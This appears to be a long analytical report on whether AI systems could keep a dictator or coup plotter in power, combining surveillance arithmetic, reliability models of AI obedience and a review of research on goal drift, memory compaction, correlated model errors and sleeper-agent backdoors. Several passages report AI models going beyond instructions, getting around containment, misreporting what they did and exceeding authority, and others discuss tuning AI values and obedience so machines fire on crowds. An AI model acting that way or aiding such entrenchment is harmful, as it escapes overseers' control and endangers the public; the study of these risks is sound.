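Their main example is a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99 per cent accuracy. Suppose this means it is right about 99 per cent of the threats and 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 of the other 999,990 people, so only about one name in a thousand on the police's list will belong to a real threat. A system that flagged nobody would be right about 99.999 per cent of the population, so high accuracy is little evidence that such a list is useful.

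The police can ignore the list, which wastes the money spent on the system, or work through it, which takes up their time and angers thousands of families. More dissent would not make the list much more useful. In another example, one citizen in ten thousand is a threat, ten times as many as before, and the list would still hold about a hundred innocent people for every real threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI would not solve this, for three reasons. The first is that real threats are rare, and they think no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. This seems too strong. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in a hundred, the list would contain about ten innocent people and ten threats. Repeated checks could have the same effect. A separate test, also 99 per cent accurate, would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100,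 and another would cut them to about one, while losing hardly any of the real threats.

Repeated checking usually fails because human analysts are too slow. As the paper itself points out, alerts pile up when people have to verify each one. A ruler with a very large AI workforce could give each of the 10,000 names its own investigator. Rarity therefore sets a high standard, but one that can be met if the later checks rest on different evidence. A second check that relies on the same phone records as the first will repeat its mistakes.

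Their next reason is that people adapt, which undermines that condition. Once people learn that the police look for certain words, journeys or friendships, they use code, leave their phones at home and meet in person, and a model trained on last month's behaviour misjudges this month's. A plotter who leaves her phone at home escapes every test that depends on it, however many tests there are. The authors connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target.

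The police can retrain the model as habits change, and more capable AI could do this faster than a human bureaucracy. But retraining might also change an AI system's loyalty, and monthly updates would give an insider or a foreign service twelve chances a year to tamper with it. Without updates, the model will gradually become less accurate. A ruler may have to give up some accuracy to keep a system whose obedience he understands, or give up some of that understanding to keep the system accurate.

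Dictatorships also corrupt their own information. Local officials hide unrest when their superiors demand stability and invent it when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems exaggerate how reliable they are. The AI model then turns these distortions into objective-looking scores, which the ruler mistakes for knowledge.

Obedience would help here. An AI system that did what the ruler intended would have no career to protect, and it would report a riot in its district even if the news was unwelcome. If such systems replaced the local officials and wrote the reports, much of this distortion could go away. They could not remove the part that comes from the subjects themselves. People who fear punishment pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, so even an honest report of what they say in public may not show what they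 think.

A perfectly obedient AI could therefore fail to keep its ruler in power, because he would still have to know which orders to give. It would arrest 10,000 people or ignore them all if he told it to, and either order might be the wrong one.

### China's health codes

The paper's longest example is China under its "zero-covid" policy. Authorities gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and permission to travel, enter public places or leave home could depend on it. Some people got red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, after a scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest.

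Anger at the restrictions grew. In October 2022 banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on the Sitong Bridge in Beijing, and in November people in several cities protested by holding up blank sheets of paper, which were hard to censor because nothing was written on them. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the restrictions since the pandemic began. It then detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of what had happened. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

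The case supports them on the harm done by false positives. It is weaker evidence about predicting dissent, because the health codes tracked infection and the main grievance was the lockdowns. The Henan episode was also partly a problem of obedience, since local officials who controlled the codes used them for their own purposes and embarrassed the government in Beijing. A system loyal only to the centre might have refused those officials. The Communist Party kept power even though it persisted in a serious mistake for nearly three years. It reversed the mistake in a few weeks and punished some of those who had complained, which suggests that a secure ruler can repair even a large failure of knowledge.

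Anastasopoulos and Lian think such failures still weaken surveillance. Much of its power comes from people's belief that somebody may be watching, which leads them to censor themselves far beyond what the state can actually monitor. The two researchers call this the panopticon bluff, after the prison design in which a single guard could observe any inmate at any time. When people see a code turn red for no reason, or a camera fooled by a mask, the belief weakens. If each person also knows that the others have seen it, the fear that kept them all at home may disappear quickly, much as a coup succeeds once the commanders expect one another to join.

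### Whether a ruler with armed machines needs to predict

Iran seems to show that a regime can survive without good prediction. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to find women who broke the dress code, and many women went on breaking it. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979, which the cameras had not prevented. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

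They take this as evidence of how little the technology achieved. A ruler might draw a different lesson. Ceauşescu fell because his soldiers refused to go on shooting, and Iran's rulers stayed in power because enough men were willing to shoot. The foreign militias may have mattered partly because they had fewer ties to the people in the streets, and machines would have none. A ruler who was sure his machines would fire could let the opposition gather in the square and attack it there, without having to pick out ten dissidents from a million people.

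Mass killing would be a poor way to govern. It wrecks the economy that pays for the regime, unless AI also does most of the work. It might turn foreign governments and the ruler's remaining human allies against him, and some of the victims would be people he needed. But these consequences did not bring down the regime in Iran that January, and a ruler who feared for his life might accept them.

Force is much less useful against insiders. A handful of officers can plan a coup in private and carry it out in one night, so the ruler needs to learn of it beforehand. Watching insiders produces far fewer false accusations than watching a whole population. Suppose he watches 500 people who are close enough to remove him, and five of them are plotting. A system with 99 per cent accuracy would catch about five plotters and wrongly accuse about five others. He could have all ten investigated, or move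 them to posts without troops. Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI works well for identifying known individuals and confirming a suspect's identity, but they doubt that it can screen a whole population.

The 99 per cent figure is optimistic for this group, because generals and security chiefs know what the system is built to detect, and some of them may help to run it. Their plots are also too few to train a model to recognise the next one well. Still, a ruler who can disperse any crowd and closely watch a few hundred people has guarded against the ways most of Svolik's 303 dictators fell, even if he never learns what his subjects think.

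A ruler who relies on force instead of understanding his country would depend more on obedience. A ruler who understands his country can lower a tax, dismiss a hated governor or release a prisoner before anyone marches. One who relies on force learns of a grievance only when the crowd arrives, so he will face more crowds, and he cannot choose when. Each time, his machines must obey an order to use force against the crowd, the most contested order he could give. If they fail, he will have no more time to correct the failure than a plotter has during a coup.

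## The arithmetic of obedience over days and over decades

A ruler may need his AI systems to obey him on a single night in his twentieth year as badly as he did during the coup, so the length of his rule is only a rough guide to how much obedience he needs. Simple calculations from reliability engineering, the study of how long equipment keeps working, show when twenty years of rule is a harder test than a two-week coup. Nobody has measured how often an AI system would fail a usurper, so the failure rates used here are invented to illustrate the calculations.

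### Tasks, days and decisions

"Short-term obedience" can refer to the length of a single task, to calendar time, or to the number of decisions an AI system makes. For a human guard these mostly increase together, but for AI one can increase without the others.

METR's time horizons measure task length. An AI system that lost track of any job longer than a working day could still run a customs post for decades, because clearing each lorry takes an hour. But it might fail to reorganise a province's police force, which is a single job lasting several months.

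Calendar time matters because software updates and attacks by foreign services or insiders continue on days when the system itself does nothing.

If a system has a small chance of going wrong each time it acts, its total risk depends on how many decisions it makes. Suppose that one decision in a million is a fatal lapse. If the forces in a coup make 10,000 decisions a day for 14 days, they make 140,000 in all and have a 13 per cent chance of at least one fatal lapse. If the system that guards the ruler's residence makes ten decisions a day for 20 years, it makes 73,000 and has a 7 per cent chance. The guard's risk is lower because it makes only about half as many decisions, even though its job lasts about 500 times as long.

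A ruler should choose among these measures according to what makes his AI fail. The calculations below use days because people date coups and reigns that way, but a day of street fighting is more dangerous than a quiet one.

### A small daily risk over a long time

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per day of a lapse serious enough to cost the ruler power, given that none has happened yet. If h is the same every day, the chance of getting through one day is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through two is (1 − h) × (1 − h). For a small h and any number of days T, the chance of no fatal lapse is very nearly

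S(T) = e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. According to NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the reliability handbook of the American standards institute, this is the only distribution of lifetimes with a constant failure rate.

Suppose that h, the daily chance of a fatal lapse, is 0.1 per cent. The chance of no fatal lapse in 14 days is then 98.6 per cent. Over 20 years, or 7,300 days, it is 0.07 per cent, about one in 1,500. About half of all rulers with such a system would lose power within two years.

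The formula also gives the highest hazard rate, h, that still leaves a ruler with a given chance of success. For a 90 per cent chance, the limit is 0.75 per cent a day over 14 days and 0.0014 per cent a day over 20 years. The 20-year limit is about 520 times lower because the period is about 520 times as long.

A successful coup is therefore weak evidence that an AI system will keep obeying for years. A system with a hazard rate of 0.75 per cent a day obeys throughout a fortnight nine times out of ten but has practically no chance of doing so for 20 years. Even a system with a hazard rate of 19 per cent a day would obey throughout a fortnight about one time in twenty.

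The ruler could learn more by testing a thousand copies for a fortnight. If none of them failed, he could be fairly sure that the hazard rate was below about 0.02 per cent a day, but that limit is still about 15 times too high for a 90 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Even this assumes that each copy supplies separate evidence, and if a thousand identical copies face the same situation and react the same way, he has run only one test.

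### Lapses that somebody catches

The calculations so far assume that nobody corrects a lapse in time. Let c be the share of otherwise fatal lapses that a person or another AI system corrects before they do harm. The hazard rate then falls from h to h(1 − c).

If the chance of a lapse in obedience is 0.1 per cent a day, a ruler should expect about seven lapses in 20 years. If lapses can't be repaired, the first one ends his rule, and his chance of lasting 20 years is 0.07 per cent. If he catches 99 per cent of them in time, that chance rises to 93 per cent. The table gives the chance of avoiding a fatal lapse for different values of c. Its last column covers 42 years, the length of Qaddafi's rule in Libya.

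| Share of lapses caught | 3 years | 20 years | 42 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.07% | 0.00002% |
| 90% | 90% | 48% | 22% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Repairing lapses in obedience helps a great deal, but even a ruler who catches nine out of ten is slightly more likely to lose power within 20 years than to keep it.

Some failures also stay hidden until somebody needs the equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides on safety systems, separate dangerous failures that operators detect from those that remain undetected until a test. In the standard formula, the chance that a single device fails when needed is roughly its rate of hidden failures multiplied by half the time between tests. If each of a ruler's riot-control machines developed hidden faults at a rate of 0.1 per cent a day and he tested them every 30 days, each would be faulty about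 1.5 per cent of the time. Weekly tests would cut this to 0.35 per cent.

This formula assumes that the tests are perfect, which may be reasonable for a valve, since it behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency. But a deceptively misaligned AI, which appears obedient while pursuing other goals, might pass every drill and then refuse the real order. Even an honest system might treat an order to clear an empty parade ground differently from an order to fire on a crowd. The ruler's estimate of c would then be highest for routine work and least reliable for the orders that matter most to him. Resetting the system to an earlier version would also help little if that version had the same hidden fault.

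### A dangerous first day

These sums use the same risk for every day of a coup. The first day is probably more dangerous, since it may be the first time that anyone contests the AI's orders. Suppose that the first day has a 10 per cent chance of fatal failure and the other 13 days carry the ordinary risk of 0.1 per cent each. The coup then succeeds about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for 20 years of rule with good repair, so the shorter test is harder. The two chances are equal when the first day's risk is about 6 per cent.

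However, this comparison assumes that only the plotter faces a crisis. If the ruler faces a single day as dangerous as the first day of the coup, with no time to repair anything, his chance of lasting 20 years falls from 93 to 84 per cent, which is below the plotter's 89 per cent. If he faces six such days, he is slightly more likely to fall than to last. A ruler who met every grievance with force might face six in a few years.

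Whether the risks of these crises add up in this way depends on what causes the failures. Suppose the 10 per cent is the chance that the model has a flaw that makes it refuse any order to fire on a crowd. If the machines fire the first time, the ruler learns that the flaw is absent, and similar orders will be much safer for him until he changes the model. But if the 10 per cent comes from one-off accidents, such as a garbled message or a rival's forged order, he learns almost nothing from the first success, and the next crisis is just as dangerous.

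### Whether the hazard rate stays the same

A constant hazard rate simplifies the calculation, but a different assumption can greatly change the result. Suppose half of a large group of would-be rulers have AI systems with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a day, the other half have systems with a rate of 0.001 per cent, and nobody knows which is which. About 93 per cent of the rulers get through the first fortnight, the same as if every system had a constant rate of 0.5 per cent. After 20 years, 46 per cent are still in power, whereas practically none would be at a constant 0.5 per cent. The average risk falls over time because the unreliable systems fail early, even though no system becomes more reliable.

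If a ruler doesn't know his system's hazard rate, his chance of lasting 20 years is close to the chance that he happens to have one of the very reliable systems, and it depends little on the average rate.

Researchers who study how AI agents fail at long tasks have run into the same problem. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord added in a footnote that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, and that mixing easy and hard tasks would make the chance of failure per minute appear to fall even if it were constant within each task.

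In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the formula. The chance of success becomes e^(−(t/s)^k), where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. Ord also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for how long a task an agent can complete 99 per cent of the time. Rulers would need at least 99 per cent reliability.

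*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show a falling hazard, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Zhao therefore also looks at repeated runs of the same task. If the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that succeeds at a task once will usually succeed again, so the chance that two runs both succeed provides information that a single run does not.

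The repeated runs are evidence against a constant or falling hazard for the five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao stresses that these results rest on assumptions that nobody can check from the data, and that longer tasks may be harder for AI than their length suggests.

All of these researchers studied failures of competence on tasks that take people minutes or hours, so their results don't show whether a ruler's AI will grow less obedient over several years. They do show how hard it is to learn the shape of a hazard curve, even with tens of thousands of test runs. The shape matters a lot over long periods. If the chance of getting through 14 days is 98.6 per cent and the hazard is constant, the chance of lasting 20 years without any repair is 0.07 per cent. If the hazard instead falls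 as Hamilton's k of 0.6 implies, the chance is 55 per cent. With a k of 1.2, it is practically zero.

Engineers often describe a machine's failure rate with a bathtub curve, which starts high, falls and stays flat for a long time, then rises again as the machine wears out. NIST recommends modeling the flat part with a constant failure rate. If an AI system helps to run a state, its failure rate might return to the high early level whenever the ruler replaces the model, because each new model could have undiscovered faults. The rate might also rise without a change of model, as foreign services and officers discover the model's weaknesses.

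The formula still works when the failure rate changes because, as NIST explains, engineers can approximate a changing rate with a separate constant rate for each week or month. The ruler who catches 99 per cent of lapses has a 93 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. If every replacement of the model makes the risk ten times higher for the next 30 days, replacing it once a year lowers his chance to 88 per cent. If he replaces it every month, the risk stays ten times higher throughout and his chance falls to 48 per cent. Leaving the model alone would avoid these increases in risk but would give his enemies more time to study it.

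### Systems that fail together

A careful ruler might give the same order to three systems, rather than trust one, and act on whatever at least two of them decide. If each fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each system's failures are shared by all three, the figure is about 0.12 per cent, four times as high. Most of that comes from the shared failures, which happen 0.1 per cent of the time however many systems he adds.

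Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) it is still the default way to model common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in that standard gives beta factors from 0.5 to 10 per cent, depending on the equipment, while an older checklist goes up to 30 per cent for the worst designs. They list shared design, software, procedures and maintenance staff among the things that make failures spread. Three copies of one AI model would probably have all of these in common.

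Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, recounts that they ran a million tests on each version and rejected the assumption that the versions fail independently at the 99 per cent confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually very reliable, but that several failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

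Language models seem to be even less independent. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested models that vote on people's behalf, running each model five times per voter. Anthropic's Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters, and taking the majority of the five runs did not measurably reduce errors for the worst-represented group.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, when random guessing would give 33 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A ruler who bought the best model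 from each of three suppliers might therefore get less protection than if the models' errors were independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. According to *Odds Law* (2026), n voters with correlation γ are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. By this formula, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and three models with a correlation of 0.77 to about 1.2.

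The danger of a vote depends on more than correlation. *Odds Law* also proves that if most voters tend to be right in every situation, the majority still approaches certainty of being right as voters are added, and correlation only slows this down. The permanent risk comes from situations in which most of the voters go wrong together. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) adds that two groups with the same correlation between pairs can differ in how often the majority fails. A ruler would therefore need to know whether there is any kind of order that most of his systems would refuse. An order to fire on a crowd is an obvious candidate, particularly if their makers all trained them to avoid killing civilians.

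The experiments measured mistakes about facts and preferences, so refusals could be more or less correlated than those mistakes. The correlation would probably be higher if an opponent chose the situation, because an officer who found one message that confused a guard system would send it to every copy at once.

Shared failures also limit how much repair can achieve. Suppose a second AI system checks the first and would catch every lapse except those the two share. If they share a tenth of their lapses, c cannot rise above 90 per cent, and the chance of lasting 20 years is 48 per cent instead of 93 per cent. Restoring the 93 per cent chance would require them to share no more than one lapse in a hundred. That is near the bottom of the range in IEC 61508, and the evidence on language models gives little reason to expect so low a share. A human checker might share fewer of the AI's faults,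 but would be an insider who could have reasons to let a lapse pass.

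## What is known about AI obedience over long periods

Nobody has followed an AI system for years to see whether it keeps obeying the same person. The evidence comes from experiments that compress a long job into a short run, and from what AI companies have reported about their own models. It suggests that the passage of time weakens obedience less than particular events do, such as a change of orders, a bad summary of earlier work or the arrival of a new model.

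### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon measures a model's competence, not its obedience. It is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR gives the model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth has been faster since.

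A time horizon of ten hours means that a model completes about half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours, though the model may need only a fraction of that time. A ruler needs a much higher success rate. If the chance of failure stays constant during a task, a model with a ten-hour horizon reaches 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes.

METR's time-horizon tests start each task with a fresh copy of the AI, and nobody tries to countermand its instructions or capture it partway through. A longer time horizon therefore means a ruler can delegate longer jobs, but it gives him no reason to expect the AI to be loyal in the third year of his rule.

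*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also measures task success rather than obedience. Across 10,664 runs of nine models, success fell as tasks grew longer. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the decline best fitted a constant chance of failure at each step, much as Ord first proposed for METR's tasks. In the others, strong models succeeded almost every time up to a critical length and then failed abruptly. If obedience failed in the same abrupt way, a ruler could see years of good service and have no warning before it ended.

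### Whether one copy keeps to its goal

Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an AI agent's gradual departure from the goal its user set. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by putting four models from 2024 in charge of a fictional investment fund. Each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its record, told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers then used news stories and emails to push it towards the other goal, without ever ordering it to switch. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those of an agent under no pressure, and ran each test 20 times.

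When the prompt only stated the goal of profit, the agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 simulated quarters, so all of them drifted a long way. Adding a reminder that profit was their only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

A harder test told the agents to pursue profit as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer they pursued profit, the worse they were at returning. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest of the four, returned almost perfectly after 64 quarters, when its record held more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents that failed to return were more likely to keep the shares they had bought for profit than to buy more of them.

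A ruler might similarly tell a police system to suspend the ordinary rules during an emergency and restore them afterwards. On this evidence, the system might stop making emergency arrests but keep holding the people it had already arrested.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the detour with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most agents drifted much less, so the length of the record explains little. When they kept the messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be copying their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

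If this is right, a long record of obedience may make a copy steadier as long as the ruler wants more of the same, and it endangers him only when he wants something different. A copy that has spent two years checking permits has two years of examples of not using force against anyone, and an order to clear a square would contradict all of them.

### How newer models did

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All kept to their goal almost perfectly through 30 quarters of pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, drifted.

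The newer models had more trouble when their orders changed. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to tell it to cut emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 consistently kept pursuing profit even though that order had been withdrawn, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless it reasoned at length before acting.

Another test gave agents one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. A ruler would want his system to behave like the GPT models, because a rival who gained access to it would give it new orders. But following the system prompt in this test was a poor predictor of whether a model would keep to its goal in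 others. Qwen3 was the next best at putting the system prompt first, yet it drifted easily in several of the other tests. A ruler would therefore have to test separately whether his system put his orders first and whether it kept to its goal.

An AI's ability to pursue a goal steadily could also work against the ruler. Menon and colleagues point out that today's models are less dangerous as deceivers because they cannot do this for long. A system that could pursue the ruler's goal for ten years could also pursue a hidden goal of its own for that long.

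### Orders that conflict with training

In the investment tests the agents had no strong reason to prefer one goal. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) chose orders that conflicted with values the models had probably learned in training, in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents 12 programming jobs in a row, with a standing rule to follow. In one setting the rule was to skip a security check to save time, while comments in the code urged the agent to do the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth job it broke the rule in all ten runs. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, it drifted from the rule much less.

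Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the rule in either version. Across the whole study, violations tended to rise with the number of jobs, but the comments had a more consistent effect.

If a ruler ordered a commercial model to use force against a crowd, the model would face a sharper version of this conflict, because its makers had trained it to avoid harming people. The crowd, the victims' families and the ruler's rivals could all keep giving it reasons to disobey for years. It might accept an order in the first week and refuse the same order in the tenth, without any malfunction.

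Models from different makers have different values. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting users' privacy when comments argued for more useful data, while the other two models drifted towards privacy. A ruler who could train his own system might therefore choose its values to reduce conflict with his orders.

### What a copy remembers

An AI agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so on a long job its software replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that compaction can silently delete the constraints on an agent. It also cites a study by Gamage, which found that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even when the prohibitions haven't been deleted.

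An AI can quickly lose safety rules when it repeatedly compresses its material. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this under an instruction to keep the safety rules. After one round, 53 per cent of the rules survived, and after five, 10 per cent did. On average, each of the last four rounds removed about a third of the remaining rules.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of compacting an agent's history from the effect of losing the limits on its authority. The agents never exceeded those limits when they had their full history or a summary that preserved the limits. They exceeded them 87 per cent of the time when the summary left the limits out.

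For a ruler, the rule missing from an AI's summary might be "take no orders from the interior minister". He could easily protect it by storing it outside the summaries and repeating it after each one, so this kind of forgetting seems avoidable once somebody knows which rules matter. The forgetting could also help him if the missing rule was one a developer had written to protect the public.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that agents can get worse from one session to the next, even though the underlying model never changes, because their stored memory drifts. Some of that memory is harder to protect because it does not consist of rules. The decline can go unnoticed because the replies are still well formed. A ruler who refused all updates could therefore still see the AI's behaviour change.

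### A year in a simulated business

Other experiments have agents run a vending-machine business. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave them simple tasks, but their performance often deteriorated over long runs. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a successor extends the simulation to a full year, and a further version, the Arena, has several agents compete, each running one machine.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails that agents running on 13 different models sent one another in 20 of these simulated years. They classed 12.6 per cent as misaligned, meaning the email contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about a tenth every 30 simulated days, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect a rise. If the decline held all year,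 the odds would have ended at about a quarter of their starting level.

The decline in bad behavior also appeared within the runs of individual agents, so the bankruptcy of badly behaved agents cannot fully explain it. The agents may have tested one another early on and then settled into a routine, but the researchers could not tell. The decline is evidence against the idea that long service always makes an AI system behave worse.

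It is weaker evidence about obedience because the agents were told to run a profitable business and were given no instructions about honest dealing. An agent that lied to a competitor may have been doing what its owner wanted.

The emails raise more doubt about how well AI officials would keep a ruler informed. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their own bank records. In 73 per cent of cases, the agent had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. An AI official with no career to protect may have no motive to hide a riot from the ruler, but it could still send him a false report through carelessness. False and manipulative messages also seemed to spread. An agent that had recently received one from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of replying with another.

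### Scattered errors and consistent ones

A ruler would want to know whether a failing system was muddled or had turned against his orders. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these possibilities by running each question or task many times, usually at least 30. If a model keeps making the same mistake, they call the error bias. If its mistakes differ from run to run, they call it variance. The total is

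error = bias² + variance

and they use "incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but seemed, if anything, less coherent on the hardest ones.

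Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex work, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a claim about the mix of errors, so a model may make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them are scattered.

Scattered errors are less of a problem for a ruler than consistent ones, because several copies of the AI can outvote a copy that errs. When the researchers averaged repeated answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They warn that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, since it cannot take back an action and try again. Voting before each action would avoid that problem but take time, which a ruler may lack in a crisis.

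The errors most dangerous to a ruler who relies on AI are probably consistent ones, such as a trained refusal to fire on civilians, which a vote among copies of the model would not correct. Hägele and colleagues expect bias, meaning consistent error, to dominate where developers have trained a model towards the wrong objective, though they believe this was not a serious problem in their tasks.

### A model at work for weeks

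Companies' reports about their own models cover real work, though only over weeks or months. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model went beyond its instructions and got around its containment controls, so OpenAI paused access. Earlier models had usually given up at such obstacles. OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, the same quality that made the new model useful.

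By this account, the model pursued its user's goal too eagerly and had no rival goal of its own. It still disobeyed, because its user had not intended what it did. A security system with the same habit, ordered to stop leaks from the palace, might arrest a general whose support the ruler needed.

Longer runs made lapses more likely. They give the model more chances to take an unwanted action, and steps that each look harmless can add up to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. This agrees with the experiments on compaction, in which forgetting caused much of what looked like disobedience.

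OpenAI also added a monitor that follows an entire run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

This is the most relevant evidence from actual use, but OpenAI chose what to report and gave no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often lapses occurred or whether they became more frequent as a run went on. The problems also continued after July. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, published in September, OpenAI paused training, testing and other work with tools for its most capable systems after another agent exceeded its limits.

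### From one model to the next

A ruler may not be able to count on each new model being more obedient than the last. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to exceed what its users had authorised without checking back. It was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing one, according to Digital Trends.

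OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression. One possible cause is that training a model to push through obstacles also makes it more likely to push through limits. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits.

The models of 2025 were much better than those of 2024 at holding a goal under mild pressure, but a 2026 model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority. OpenAI found the decline before release. A ruler with equally good tests could keep the older model, but his AI might then be weaker than his rivals'. He would also need different tests, because OpenAI was looking for deception and for models exceeding their authority, and a new model could do neither and still obey someone else.

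A new model can also pick up its predecessor's faults from the records it inherits. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over a simulated fund after GPT-4o mini had run it for 30 quarters and drifted from its goal. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length usually recognised the right goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently throughout the study. In a second simulation, where agents ranked emergency department patients, most models recovered fully, so the danger depends on the task. A ruler could start each new model with clean records, but would lose what the old model had learned about his enemies.

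Training can also pass on a trait. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. This persistence helps a company chief who has planted a secret loyalty, but it threatens a ruler who takes over a system in which his enemies have already planted one.

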